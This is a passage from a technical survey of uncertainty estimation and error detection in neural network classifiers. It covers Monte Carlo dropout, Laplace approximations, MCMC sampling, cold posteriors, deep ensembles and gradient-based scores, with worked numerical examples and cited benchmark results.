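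ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)).

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalizes a q that strays from the prior. The bound is useful because of the identity

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D)).

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO must bring q closer to the posterior. In the example with two settings, a q of 0.5 and 0.5 has an ELBO of −3.219 in natural logarithms. Setting q to the true posterior, 0.8 and 0.2, raises the ELBO to −2.996, the logarithm of the evidence, 0.05. An optimizer can find the better q without the value of the evidence.

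A common choice of q is an independent Gaussian for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters because each weight needs a mean and a variance. Gal and Ghahramani instead chose a q that sets random columns of the weight matrices to zero, as dropout does. Estimating the first term of the ELBO with one random dropout pattern per training example gives the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the second term becomes approximately weight decay. Ordinary dropout training therefore maximizes an approximate lower bound if the strength of the weight decay matches the prior. The posterior being approximated is that of a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions built in layers.

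The derivation shows that dropout training searches for the best q within this family, but it does not establish that the best q is close to the posterior.

### Entropy and disagreement between passes

The averaged prediction does not reveal whether the passes agreed. Three quantities measure this. The entropy of a set of class probabilities p is H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes share it equally. If pass t gives probabilities p_t and the average over T passes is p̄, then

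- predictive entropy = H(p̄),
- expected entropy = (1/T) Σ H(p_t),
- mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy.

With two classes and two passes, three inputs might give these values:

| Pass 1 | Pass 2 | MSP of the average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
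| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

In the first row, each pass gives a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions disagree. In the second, both predictions are uncertain. The mutual information distinguishes these two cases, but the MSP and the predictive entropy do not. Researchers interpret the expected entropy as data uncertainty and the mutual information as model uncertainty, though they dispute how well the two can be separated in practice. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used a split of this kind to choose informative examples for labelling.

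Mutual information looks better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs than to detecting errors. If the averaged probabilities are accurate, the classifier is wrong half the time on inputs like those in the first two rows and one time in ten on inputs like the third. Mutual information gives the second and third rows the same score, so a system that relied on it alone would accept inputs like the second as readily as inputs like the third. Predictive entropy rates the first two as more uncertain than the third. With two classes, it always produces the same order as the MSP of the averaged prediction, so any improvement over an ordinary network must come from the averaging and not from the choice of entropy over MSP.

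### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. Training ends, ideally, at weights θ̂ where the loss is at a minimum and the posterior therefore at a peak. Near the peak, the log posterior is roughly a parabola that opens downwards:

log p(θ | D) ≈ log p(θ̂ | D) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂).

H is the Hessian of the loss at θ̂, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Exponentiating the negative of the quadratic approximation to the loss around θ̂ gives, after normalization, a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1, so higher curvature means that the data determine the weight more precisely.

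The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For ResNet-18, a small image network with about 11 million weights, that is more than 100 trillion entries. Daxberger and colleagues describe several ways to approximate it. The one that takes the least computation keeps only the diagonal and ignores how weights interact. Another treats each layer separately and writes its matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The last-layer form fixes all weights except those of the final layer. With 512 features and ten classes, that leaves 5,130 weights and biases and a matrix of about 26 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. With 1,000 classes, the last layer has over half a million weights, so even this form needs further simplification.

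*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) describes a last-layer version that keeps the full matrix for two sleep-scoring networks. The width of the Gaussian also depends on the prior's variance, which the operator has to set or tune.

For two classes, a known approximation shows what the method does to confidence. Let m be the gap between the two logits and v its variance under the Gaussian over weights. The probability of the leading class is then roughly

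σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)),

where σ is the softmax for two classes written as a function of the gap. The square root acts like a temperature that differs from input to input. Unlike a single fixed temperature, it can reorder two-class predictions. An input with a gap of 3 normally gets 0.95 and one with a gap of 2 gets 0.88. If the first gap has a variance of 8 and the second has almost none, the first drops to 0.81 and falls behind.

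The correction also limits the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks far from the training data. In the earlier example, the gap was 0.5α and the MSP reached 0.99995 at α = 20. With a last-layer Laplace approximation, the standard deviation of the gap eventually grows in proportion to α. If the standard deviation is also 0.5α, the confidence is 0.70 at α = 2 and 0.83 at α = 20, and it stays below 0.84 for any larger α. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for the method, credits a 2020 paper by Kristiadi and colleagues with showing that some uncertainty over the weights fixes this overconfidence. But whether the method helps with everyday errors depends on the size of v on ordinary photographs, which the theory does not determine.

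Daxberger and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that the Laplace approximation is competitive with more popular Bayesian methods and costs much less.

### Sampling the posterior with Markov chains

A Gaussian around one solution may miss most of the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step, the basic algorithm proposes a new setting of the weights and compares its posterior probability with that of the current one. The chain moves to the new setting if it is more probable, and otherwise moves there with a probability equal to the new setting's posterior probability divided by the current one's. The evidence cancels out of this ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it.

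In the example with two settings, A is four times as probable as B. A chain at B always accepts a move to A, and a chain at A accepts a move to B one time in four. In the long run, the chain spends 80 per cent of its steps at A, which matches A's posterior probability.

Random proposals rarely succeed when a network has millions of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead simulates a particle that gets a random push and slides across the posterior surface to distant but still probable settings. Each small step needs the gradient of the loss on the entire training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran this method on a 20-layer ResNet, using 512 specialized processors and 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each sample took 70,248 steps. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept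 720 in total. This took as much computation as over 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. They intended it as a research tool, not a practical method.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) requires less computation. It resembles ordinary training with random noise added to each update, and it computes gradients on small batches. It usually skips the accept-or-reject rule, so its samples only approximate the posterior.

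| Method | Work in training | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | None beyond ordinary dropout training | T passes, often 20 |
| Variational inference, independent Gaussians | Twice the parameters | 50 sampled networks in Izmailov and colleagues' test |
| Last-layer Laplace | One curvature computation after training | One pass, then samples of the last layer or a formula |
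| SGLD | 10,000 epochs in the same test | 900 sampled networks |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Over 60 million epochs | 720 sampled networks |

### Duplicated data and the dropout rate

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout measures risk, the randomness of outcomes, and not model uncertainty, which should shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer supported the objection with a short proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Training with a fixed dropout rate minimizes the average loss over the examples. Copying every example leaves this average unchanged, so the trained weights and the spread of predictions across passes also stay the same. An exact posterior would change with more data. In the two-setting example, a second, independent set of observations with the same likelihoods would bring the combined likelihoods to 0.0064 and 0.0004,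 and the probability of A would rise from 0.80 to 0.94.

Osband and colleagues call the result "somewhat contrived", since real data sets do not grow by duplication. New and different examples change the weights and can bring the passes closer together. The proof also keeps the strength of the weight decay constant, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation weakens it as the data set grows. Even then, the dropout rate stays at the value the user chose. The rate directly affects how far the passes spread, but users often choose it for reasons other than this spread. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), for example, reports the best accuracy at rates between 8 and 18 per cent and uses 12.5 per cent to maximize accuracy.

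*Concrete Dropout* (2017) responds by learning the dropout rate through gradient descent, with a penalty derived from the Bayesian interpretation, and reports better-calibrated uncertainty in large models. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but note that it gives no guarantee about the remaining error relative to exact inference.

The objection is probably less damaging for error detection than for the sequential decisions that Osband and colleagues study. An agent exploring an environment needs to know how large its uncertainty is, while a detector only has to rank inputs correctly by uncertainty. A spread that is too wide by a similar factor on every input could still give the correct ranking.

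### Cold posteriors

All these methods assume that the exact Bayesian average would be worth having. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, challenged that assumption. They sampled from a modified posterior

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T),

where T is now a temperature that acts on the distribution over weights and not on the logits. T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior. Lower values, called cold posteriors, concentrate on the best-fitting weights, as though the data contained more evidence than they do. At T = ½, the probability of A in the two-setting example rises to 0.94, the same as after seeing the data twice.

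If the model and the prior are sound, the posterior at temperature T = 1 should predict best. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy, likelihood and calibration all improved at temperatures well below 1. At T = 1, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network trained normally. The best temperature for film reviews was between about 0.01 and 0.2. They also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors (T < 1), one of them because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues questioned whether a more accurate approximation would be useful if the true posterior predicts poorly.

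Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, attributed the benefit of lower temperatures to the prior. Common priors imply much noisier labels than CIFAR-10 or MNIST contain, and a lower temperature partly corrects this. Izmailov and colleagues traced the benefit mainly to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. The copies add information that the standard formula does not count, so lowering the temperature somewhat may be reasonable. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the benefit disappeared. In their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried.

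These two explanations are compatible, but they only partly justify the Bayesian average. Most competitive image classifiers use augmentation, so a practitioner who wants good predictions from a posterior may still have to tune its temperature.

### Near-exact posteriors on unfamiliar images

Izmailov and colleagues used their computationally demanding samples to test how well a nearly exact posterior performs. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging predictions over the samples gave better accuracy and likelihood than a single network, SGLD, variational inference or an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. For some images, some samples gave the true class a probability near 1 and others a probability near 0, much like the contradicting passes in the entropy table. Averaging these overconfident predictions produced a less confident one.

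On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the kind of shifted input for which people often recommend Bayesian methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worst of all the methods, and at high levels of corruption it did worse than a single ordinary network. Ensembles and SGLD did better, although they approximate the exact posterior less closely. Lowering the posterior temperature helped considerably. The test measured accuracy and likelihood, not whether the confidence scores still ranked errors below right answers.

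They also tested the MSP of the averaged prediction as a detector of OOD images:

| Detector, trained on CIFAR-10 | AUROC against CIFAR-100 | AUROC against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis, a score based on feature distances | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The near-exact posterior improved on the ensemble by 0.004 and 0.028, but it required an enormous amount of computation and still did worse than a score designed for the task. Dropout and other approximations that need less computation therefore seem unlikely to match that score just by approximating the posterior more closely.

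### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies do not show that dropout or Laplace is generally better at finding errors. *laplax* reports that Laplace performs comparably to other methods on a benchmark that tests whether scores separate the kinds of uncertainty. This supports using Laplace as a low-compute option but gives no reason to expect it to detect errors better.

*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) reports results more favourable to dropout, using classifiers of brain signals recorded while a person imagines a movement. Monte Carlo dropout had the highest AUROC on two of the data sets, with medians of 0.597 and 0.737. On the first, the softmax baseline was 0.554, as estimated by the study's statistical model. That gain is small, and 0.597 is still close to chance. The study tested detection of out-of-distribution inputs, so the results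 are only weak evidence about errors on familiar ones.

Monte Carlo dropout did badly in a direct test of error detection. *SECURE-AI* (2026) applied it with 20 passes to a detector of coughs in sound recordings. The detector's wrong predictions had a lower average predictive entropy than its right ones, 0.451 against 0.571. On Coswara, one of the data sets, keeping only the least uncertain half of the predictions cut accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, whereas keeping a random half would on average have left it unchanged. The discarded half was therefore about 36 points more accurate than the half kept.

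*SECURE-AI* attributes the failure to false alarms that the network makes with high confidence in every pass. These resemble the third row of the entropy table, where the passes agree and the mutual information is zero. The averaged predictions closely matched those of the ordinary network, so the faulty ranking probably came from the network, and dropout did not correct it. A test of one detector on one kind of sound cannot show how common such failures are, but they could occur in any classifier. All dropout passes share the weights of a single trained network, so an error that does not depend on a few particular activations will tend to recur in every pass.

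## Deep ensembles and tests on shifted data, from 2017

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that share no weights, so their predictions can differ on an input where every dropout pass of a single network would make the same mistake. Ensembles had long been used to raise accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using them to produce confidence scores in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which appeared at a conference in 2017.

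### Training several networks and averaging them

The method needs almost no change to ordinary training:

1. Choose a number of networks M, by default 5, and give each its own random starting weights.
2. Train each network on the whole training set with the usual cross-entropy loss, shuffling the examples differently each time.
3. Run a new input through all M networks and average their softmax outputs: p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θ_m), where θ_m are the weights of network m.
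4. Predict the class with the largest average, and use that average or the predictive entropy as the confidence score.

Suppose five networks receive the same picture of a cat and output cat probabilities of 0.05, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, with the remaining probability going to dog. The first network alone would label the picture a dog with a confidence of 0.95, and a confidence threshold of 0.90 would not catch the error. The average cat probability is 0.62, so the ensemble predicts cat, and the picture goes to a reviewer because 0.62 is below the threshold. Averaging does not help with errors that all the networks make. If every dog in the training set stood on snow, all five might confidently label a cat on snow as a dog.

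Lakshminarayanan and colleagues interpret disagreement between the networks in an ensemble as model uncertainty. They measure it by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each network's prediction from the average prediction. For M networks, this sum equals M times the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of network.

Older ensemble methods often create differences between members by bagging, which trains each member on its own resample of the data. Each resample consists of N examples drawn with replacement from the N available, so on average it contains only 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the distinct examples. Bagging is useful when training would otherwise produce the same model every time. Neural networks already reach different solutions because their starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this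 randomness was enough and that bagging made the results worse, presumably because each network then had less data to learn from.

They also tried expanding the training set with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to raise the loss. This helped on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. They treat the step as optional.

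On ImageNet they measured only the effect of ensemble size:

| Networks | Test error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

By either measure, five networks achieve about 88 per cent of the improvement that ten do.

On the digits and the house numbers, ensembles beat Monte Carlo dropout in accuracy, log-likelihood and Brier score when both used the same number of passes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), added up or averaged over the classes, so lower is better.

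Another test used pictures of letters as inputs to the digit classifiers. The ensemble's predictive entropy on letters rose quickly as it grew, while dropout still produced near-zero entropy for some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, and averaging more networks would not flag it, because any network trained on digits would likely classify it as a 1. On a mixture of digits and letters, where every accepted letter counts as an error, many of dropout's most confident predictions were wrong, and the ensemble did much better.

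### Why separate networks differ more than samples around one solution

The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the weights, and training moves downhill through it from a random start. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated whether different starts lead to networks that make different predictions. The distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to this, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Fort and colleagues therefore measured the share of test images on which two networks predict different classes.

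"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compared separately trained networks with four ways of sampling around one trained solution: dropout, two Gaussian approximations and steps in random directions. Samples around one solution made similar predictions even when their weights were fairly far from it. Samples taken further away disagreed more, but their accuracy fell too quickly for the added disagreement to be worthwhile. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, separately trained networks disagreed more than these samples did at the same accuracy, and the gap was larger for harder tasks and stronger networks.

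The difference was also large on unfamiliar pictures. For CIFAR-10 networks given house numbers, Fort and colleagues measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a close relative of mutual information:

| Source of the predictions | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | 0.384 |
| Steps in random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
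| Gaussian that captures some correlations between weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

This helps to explain why averaging helps less with approximations such as variational inference, which usually cover only the region around one solution. Networks drawn from that region make nearly the same predictions, so averaging them does little to reduce their overconfidence.

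Gillis and Trappenberg summarise the finding as separate solutions divided by barriers of high loss. These barriers exist on a straight line between two solutions, but Fort and colleagues also reproduced an earlier finding that curved paths of low loss connect the solutions. They showed that predictions change along such a path while accuracy stays roughly constant. The members of an ensemble need to make different predictions, but they can do so without being separated by high loss in every direction.

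Networks trained separately still make some of the same errors. Two ten-class classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate would disagree on about 19 per cent of images if their errors were unrelated. Exactly one would be right on 18 per cent, and both would be wrong in different ways on 0.9 per cent. Fort and colleagues derived this limit and found that real pairs of networks disagree less often. An ensemble can repeat the shared errors with high confidence.

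### Seven methods on corrupted images, text and advertisements

In 2019, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published a large comparison under distribution shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested:

- an ordinary network with the MSP as its score
- the same network with temperature scaling
- Monte Carlo dropout throughout the network
- dropout before the last layer only
- variational inference for the weights throughout the network
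- variational inference for the last layer only
- an ensemble of ten separately trained networks.

The main image tests used 20-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet. The test images were corrupted in 16 ways, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The labels stay the same, so accuracy and calibration can still be measured.

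Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew, but ensembles remained the most accurate. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error across the corrupted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
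| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling is the clearest example of good calibration on familiar data failing to hold on shifted data. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, where the corruption did little harm, its calibration error was 2.2 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the ensemble. At the upper quartile, its error was 18.0 per cent and the ensemble's was 11.0 per cent. The temperature is set using clean validation images and stays the same when accuracy falls sharply. But the members of an ensemble tend to disagree more on corrupted images, which lowers the averaged confidence.

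Ensembles with fewer than ten members can also be useful. In a separate test of ensemble size on blurred images, Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the gain, although results kept improving slightly up to 50.

The ranking was less clear on the other data sets. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, variational inference did best under strong shift, despite having the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set. It was hard to train on larger problems, and it failed at predicting clicks on online advertisements from 37 million records. These records were shifted by replacing categorical values with random ones. Ensembles had the best median Brier score, 0.366 against 0.385 for the ordinary network, but their median calibration error of 10.0 per cent was no better than the ordinary network's 9.7. Dropout's calibration error was lower, at 8.5 per cent, and its Brier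 score was better than the ensemble's once more than 60 per cent of the values were random. Temperature scaling raised the ordinary network's calibration error to 11.3 per cent.

For text, they trained a classifier on posts about ten newsgroup subjects and tested it on posts about ten others, which they call shifted although they are OOD under the strict definition. They also tested it on sentences from an unrelated collection. Ensembles were the best at separating these inputs from the familiar posts. For DNA sequences, they trained a classifier on ten classes of bacteria and included sequences from 60 other classes in the test. Ensembles were again the best method, but fewer than 65 per cent of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. This figure depends on the proportion of unknown bacteria in the test mixture.

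Most of these measurements concern calibration and the quality of the probabilities. They support ensembles as the safer choice under shift, but they do not show how much an ensemble improves the ranking of correct predictions above wrong ones.

### How many separate networks is a method worth?

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that AUROC values for misclassification detection can't be compared between models, because each model makes different errors. They suggest plotting accuracy against the share of rejected inputs instead. The comparison is fair for OOD detection, because every model is tested on the same known and unknown inputs.

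Log-likelihood has a different flaw, because it depends on the softmax temperature, which happens to differ between methods after training. Ashukha and colleagues therefore fit a temperature for each method before computing the log-likelihood, and call the result the calibrated log-likelihood. On three of the four CIFAR architectures, this removed most of the advantage that dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation had over a single ordinary network. Much of their apparent benefit had come from a better temperature, which takes very little computation to fit.

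To put the remaining differences on one scale, they ask how many separately trained networks would do as well. If a method m with k samples has a calibrated log-likelihood CLL_m(k), and a deep ensemble (DE) of l networks has CLL_DE(l), then the deep ensemble equivalent is

DEE_m(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL_DE(l) ≥ CLL_m(k),

with straight lines between whole numbers. The ImageNet values of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues can illustrate this, although they had not adjusted the temperature. Two networks reached a negative log-likelihood of 0.867 and three reached 0.836. A method that needed 50 samples to reach 0.850 would be worth about 2.5 networks.

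Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 on ImageNet. Deep ensembles did best. Next came methods that repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during one long run, so that it visits several solutions, and save the weights each time. Methods that collect several sets of weights around one solution ranked below these, and dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation did worst. Many popular methods had to average dozens of samples to match a handful of separate networks. The ranking follows how widely each method explores, which agrees with Fort and colleagues' account.

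The scale assumes well-trained ensemble members. On CIFAR-10, about 70 saved weight settings from one wide ResNet run matched an ensemble of 100 separate networks, which Ashukha and colleagues take as a hint that the separate networks had not trained long enough. The study covers only inputs similar to the training data, so it does not replace the tests on shifted data.

### Would one larger network do as well?

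An ensemble of five networks uses five times the computation of one member. A single larger network could use the same amount. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that such a network can provide the same benefits if it is as accurate as the ensemble.

They start by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty into disagreement and the uncertainty of the single members. For class probabilities p, let U(p) = 1 − Σ p_k², which is zero for a fully confident prediction. With p̄ as the average over members,

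U(p̄) = variance between members + average U of the members.

Two networks that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have an average U of 0.18 and a variance of 0.32. Their averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with a U of 0.5.

If disagreement between ensemble members reflects unfamiliarity itself, it should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones even when the individual members are equally uncertain about both. Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet and found almost no such difference. Disagreement rose under shift, but only as much as the individual members' rising uncertainty would predict. Their shifted data were corrupted images and newly collected pictures of the known classes, so the result may not hold for OOD inputs such as letters given to a digit classifier.

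They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider ResNet. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs. Both models improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set. The Brier score of an ensemble equals the average Brier score of its members minus the variance between their predictions. This variance, which measures the members' disagreement, is therefore the gain from averaging, and the experiment suggests that a larger network makes most of the same gain.

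A third test examined whether ensembles are more robust to shifted images than their accuracy on familiar images predicts. Among single networks, the errors on familiar and shifted images have a nearly linear relationship. Ensembles fell on practically the same line, and they also showed no advantage in the same comparison for likelihood, Brier score and a calibration measure. Ensembles of different architectures did no better.

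Ovadia and colleagues had reached a different result three years earlier. They doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks to check whether the ensemble's advantage came from its size, and the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong shift. The two findings are compatible, mainly because Abe and colleagues' claim concerns single networks that already match the ensemble on familiar images, which extra width does not guarantee. The wider networks were also still smaller than the ensemble, since doubling the filters multiplies the weights of a typical layer by about four, while the ensemble had ten times as many weights as one network.

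The dispute is therefore about how easily someone can train such a network. Abe and colleagues concede that this can be difficult and that ensembling reliably improves any given model. Gillis and Trappenberg, writing in 2026, cite Abe and colleagues' work as a caution against treating ensembles as the gold standard. For error detection, the question is more open than that paper's title suggests, because accuracy, likelihood and calibration do not separately measure how well a network's confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones. Galil and colleagues compared 523 classifiers and found that a more accurate network can still be worse at avoiding confident errors. A larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy without matching its ranking, or could exceed the ensemble on both.

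Abe and colleagues also advise against treating ensemble members as samples from the Bayesian posterior, because such samples should vary more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data at the same level of single-member uncertainty. Others defend a Bayesian interpretation, although the choice of interpretation does not change an ensemble's scores. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 argument that ensembles average over several peaks of the posterior, and a 2023 paper that links ensembles more rigorously to variational inference.

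### Cheaper ensembles and what they give up

BatchEnsemble keeps one shared weight matrix W per layer and gives each ensemble member m two short vectors, r_m and s_m. The member uses the weights W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ), which multiplies each entry of W by one number from each vector. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Five separate copies need 1,310,720, while a five-member BatchEnsemble adds 5 × (512 + 512) = 5,120 numbers to a single copy, an increase of 2 per cent. This saves memory but not computation, because each member still needs its own pass through the network.

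Ensemble members can also share their early layers, called the trunk, and split into separate heads near the output. If each head makes up a tenth of a single network, an ensemble with five heads needs 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4 times the weights and computation of that network. But the heads all receive the same features, so if the trunk loses the detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog, no head can recover it, and they may all make the same error.

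Saving weights at several points of one training run reduces the computation needed for training. Ashukha and colleagues found that such methods needed two to five times fewer training epochs than a deep ensemble of equal quality on the CIFAR sets. But they also needed more saved networks, so predictions took up to 25 times as much computation. This makes them a poor choice for a classifier that will process millions of images.

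Distillation trains one student network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged output, so a prediction takes a single pass. The cost moves into training, which requires the five original networks and then the student. The costs for five members, relative to one ordinary network, are roughly:

| Form | Stored weights | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 5 | 5 |
| BatchEnsemble, layers of the size above | 1.02 | 5 |
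| Shared trunk, heads one tenth of the network | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Five saved points of one run | 5 | 5 |
| Distilled student of the same size | 1 | 1 |

Distillation loses the disagreement between the ensemble's networks. The first two rows of the earlier entropy table, one with contradictory predictions and one with uncertain ones, would give the student the same target, so it can learn the predictive entropy but not the mutual information. This may matter little for finding errors on familiar inputs, and Galil and colleagues found that distillation usually improved a network's AUROC. A greater concern is that the student learns the ensemble's averages only on its training inputs, so it may not reproduce the ensemble's low confidence on inputs unlike those. Hydra, a method from 2020, keeps some of the disagreement by giving the student a shared trunk and one head for each original network.

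The dispute over whether ensembles are necessary also applies to these more efficient methods. Abe and colleagues ran their robustness test on BatchEnsemble, Monte Carlo dropout and MIMO, which trains several subnetworks inside one network. None was more robust to shift than expected from its accuracy on images like those it was trained on.

### Averaging over altered copies of the input

Test-time augmentation varies the input instead of the weights. The program makes several altered copies of a picture, for example by cropping or mirroring it, runs each through the network and averages the outputs. This requires no extra training. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues found that a single network with test-time augmentation came close to a deep ensemble with the same number of forward passes in calibrated log-likelihood. Giving each member of an ensemble a different altered copy also improved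 the ensemble without adding passes. On the small CIFAR images, the gain for strong ensembles was modest.

Strong cropping raised the ensembles' accuracy on ImageNet but damaged their calibration until temperature scaling restored it. Alterations can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 on the full picture and 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 on four crops, some of which cut off the ears. The average is 0.47, so the prediction changes from cat to dog. Its confidence is only 0.53, so a threshold would probably catch this error. A threshold might not catch the error when a letter b is mirrored, because any good classifier will confidently call it a d. The operator therefore has to choose alterations that preserve the class.

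### Large pretrained classifiers

Gillis and Trappenberg report that five members remain common practice and that the main limitation is the computation required, which grows linearly with the number of members. Classifiers that begin from a large pretrained network present another difficulty. Most users cannot train five such networks from scratch, so they fine-tune one set of downloaded weights, often with a new random final layer. The members therefore share almost all of their initial weights.

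Fort and colleagues' experiments suggest that starting all the networks in an ensemble from the same weights makes them less varied. They found that differences in starting weights contribute more to disagreement between networks than differences in the order of the training examples. They also tested a sampling method that visits several solutions in one run. These solutions differed less than those of separately trained networks, which they attribute to the shared start. The experiments used fairly small networks trained from scratch, so the loss of variety in fine-tuning has to be measured separately.

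Combining different public models avoids the shared starting point and requires no training. Abe and colleagues did this with 78 ImageNet classifiers, grouping them by accuracy and drawing four at random from each group. These ensembles were no more robust to shift than single models of equal accuracy. A user who already has several good classifiers can still gain accuracy by averaging their predictions, but each added model increases the computation needed for every prediction.

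## Gradient scores and trained error detectors, from 2018

An ensemble requires several trained networks, and many users have only one. In 2018, Oberdiek and colleagues proposed a score for a single trained network, based on how much training would change its weights if the predicted class were the true one. They also trained a meta-classifier, a small second model that combines several such scores to estimate whether the network's prediction is right.

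### Treating the prediction as the true label

Training adjusts the weights by means of the gradient, which contains one number per weight and shows how the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Computing the loss requires a label, and a new input has none. Oberdiek and colleagues therefore substitute the network's own answer:

1. Run the input through the network and take the class ŷ with the largest softmax output.
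2. Compute the negative log-likelihood as if ŷ were the true class: L = −log p(ŷ).
3. Compute the gradient of L for the weights of each layer, but leave the weights as they are.
4. Summarize each layer's gradient in a few numbers: the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean norm, the minimum, maximum and mean, and two measures of the distribution's shape (skewness and kurtosis).

A large gradient means the network would have much to relearn even if its prediction were correct. This "re-learning-stress" is interpreted as uncertainty. The hope was that gradients from all layers would contain information that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) lacks.

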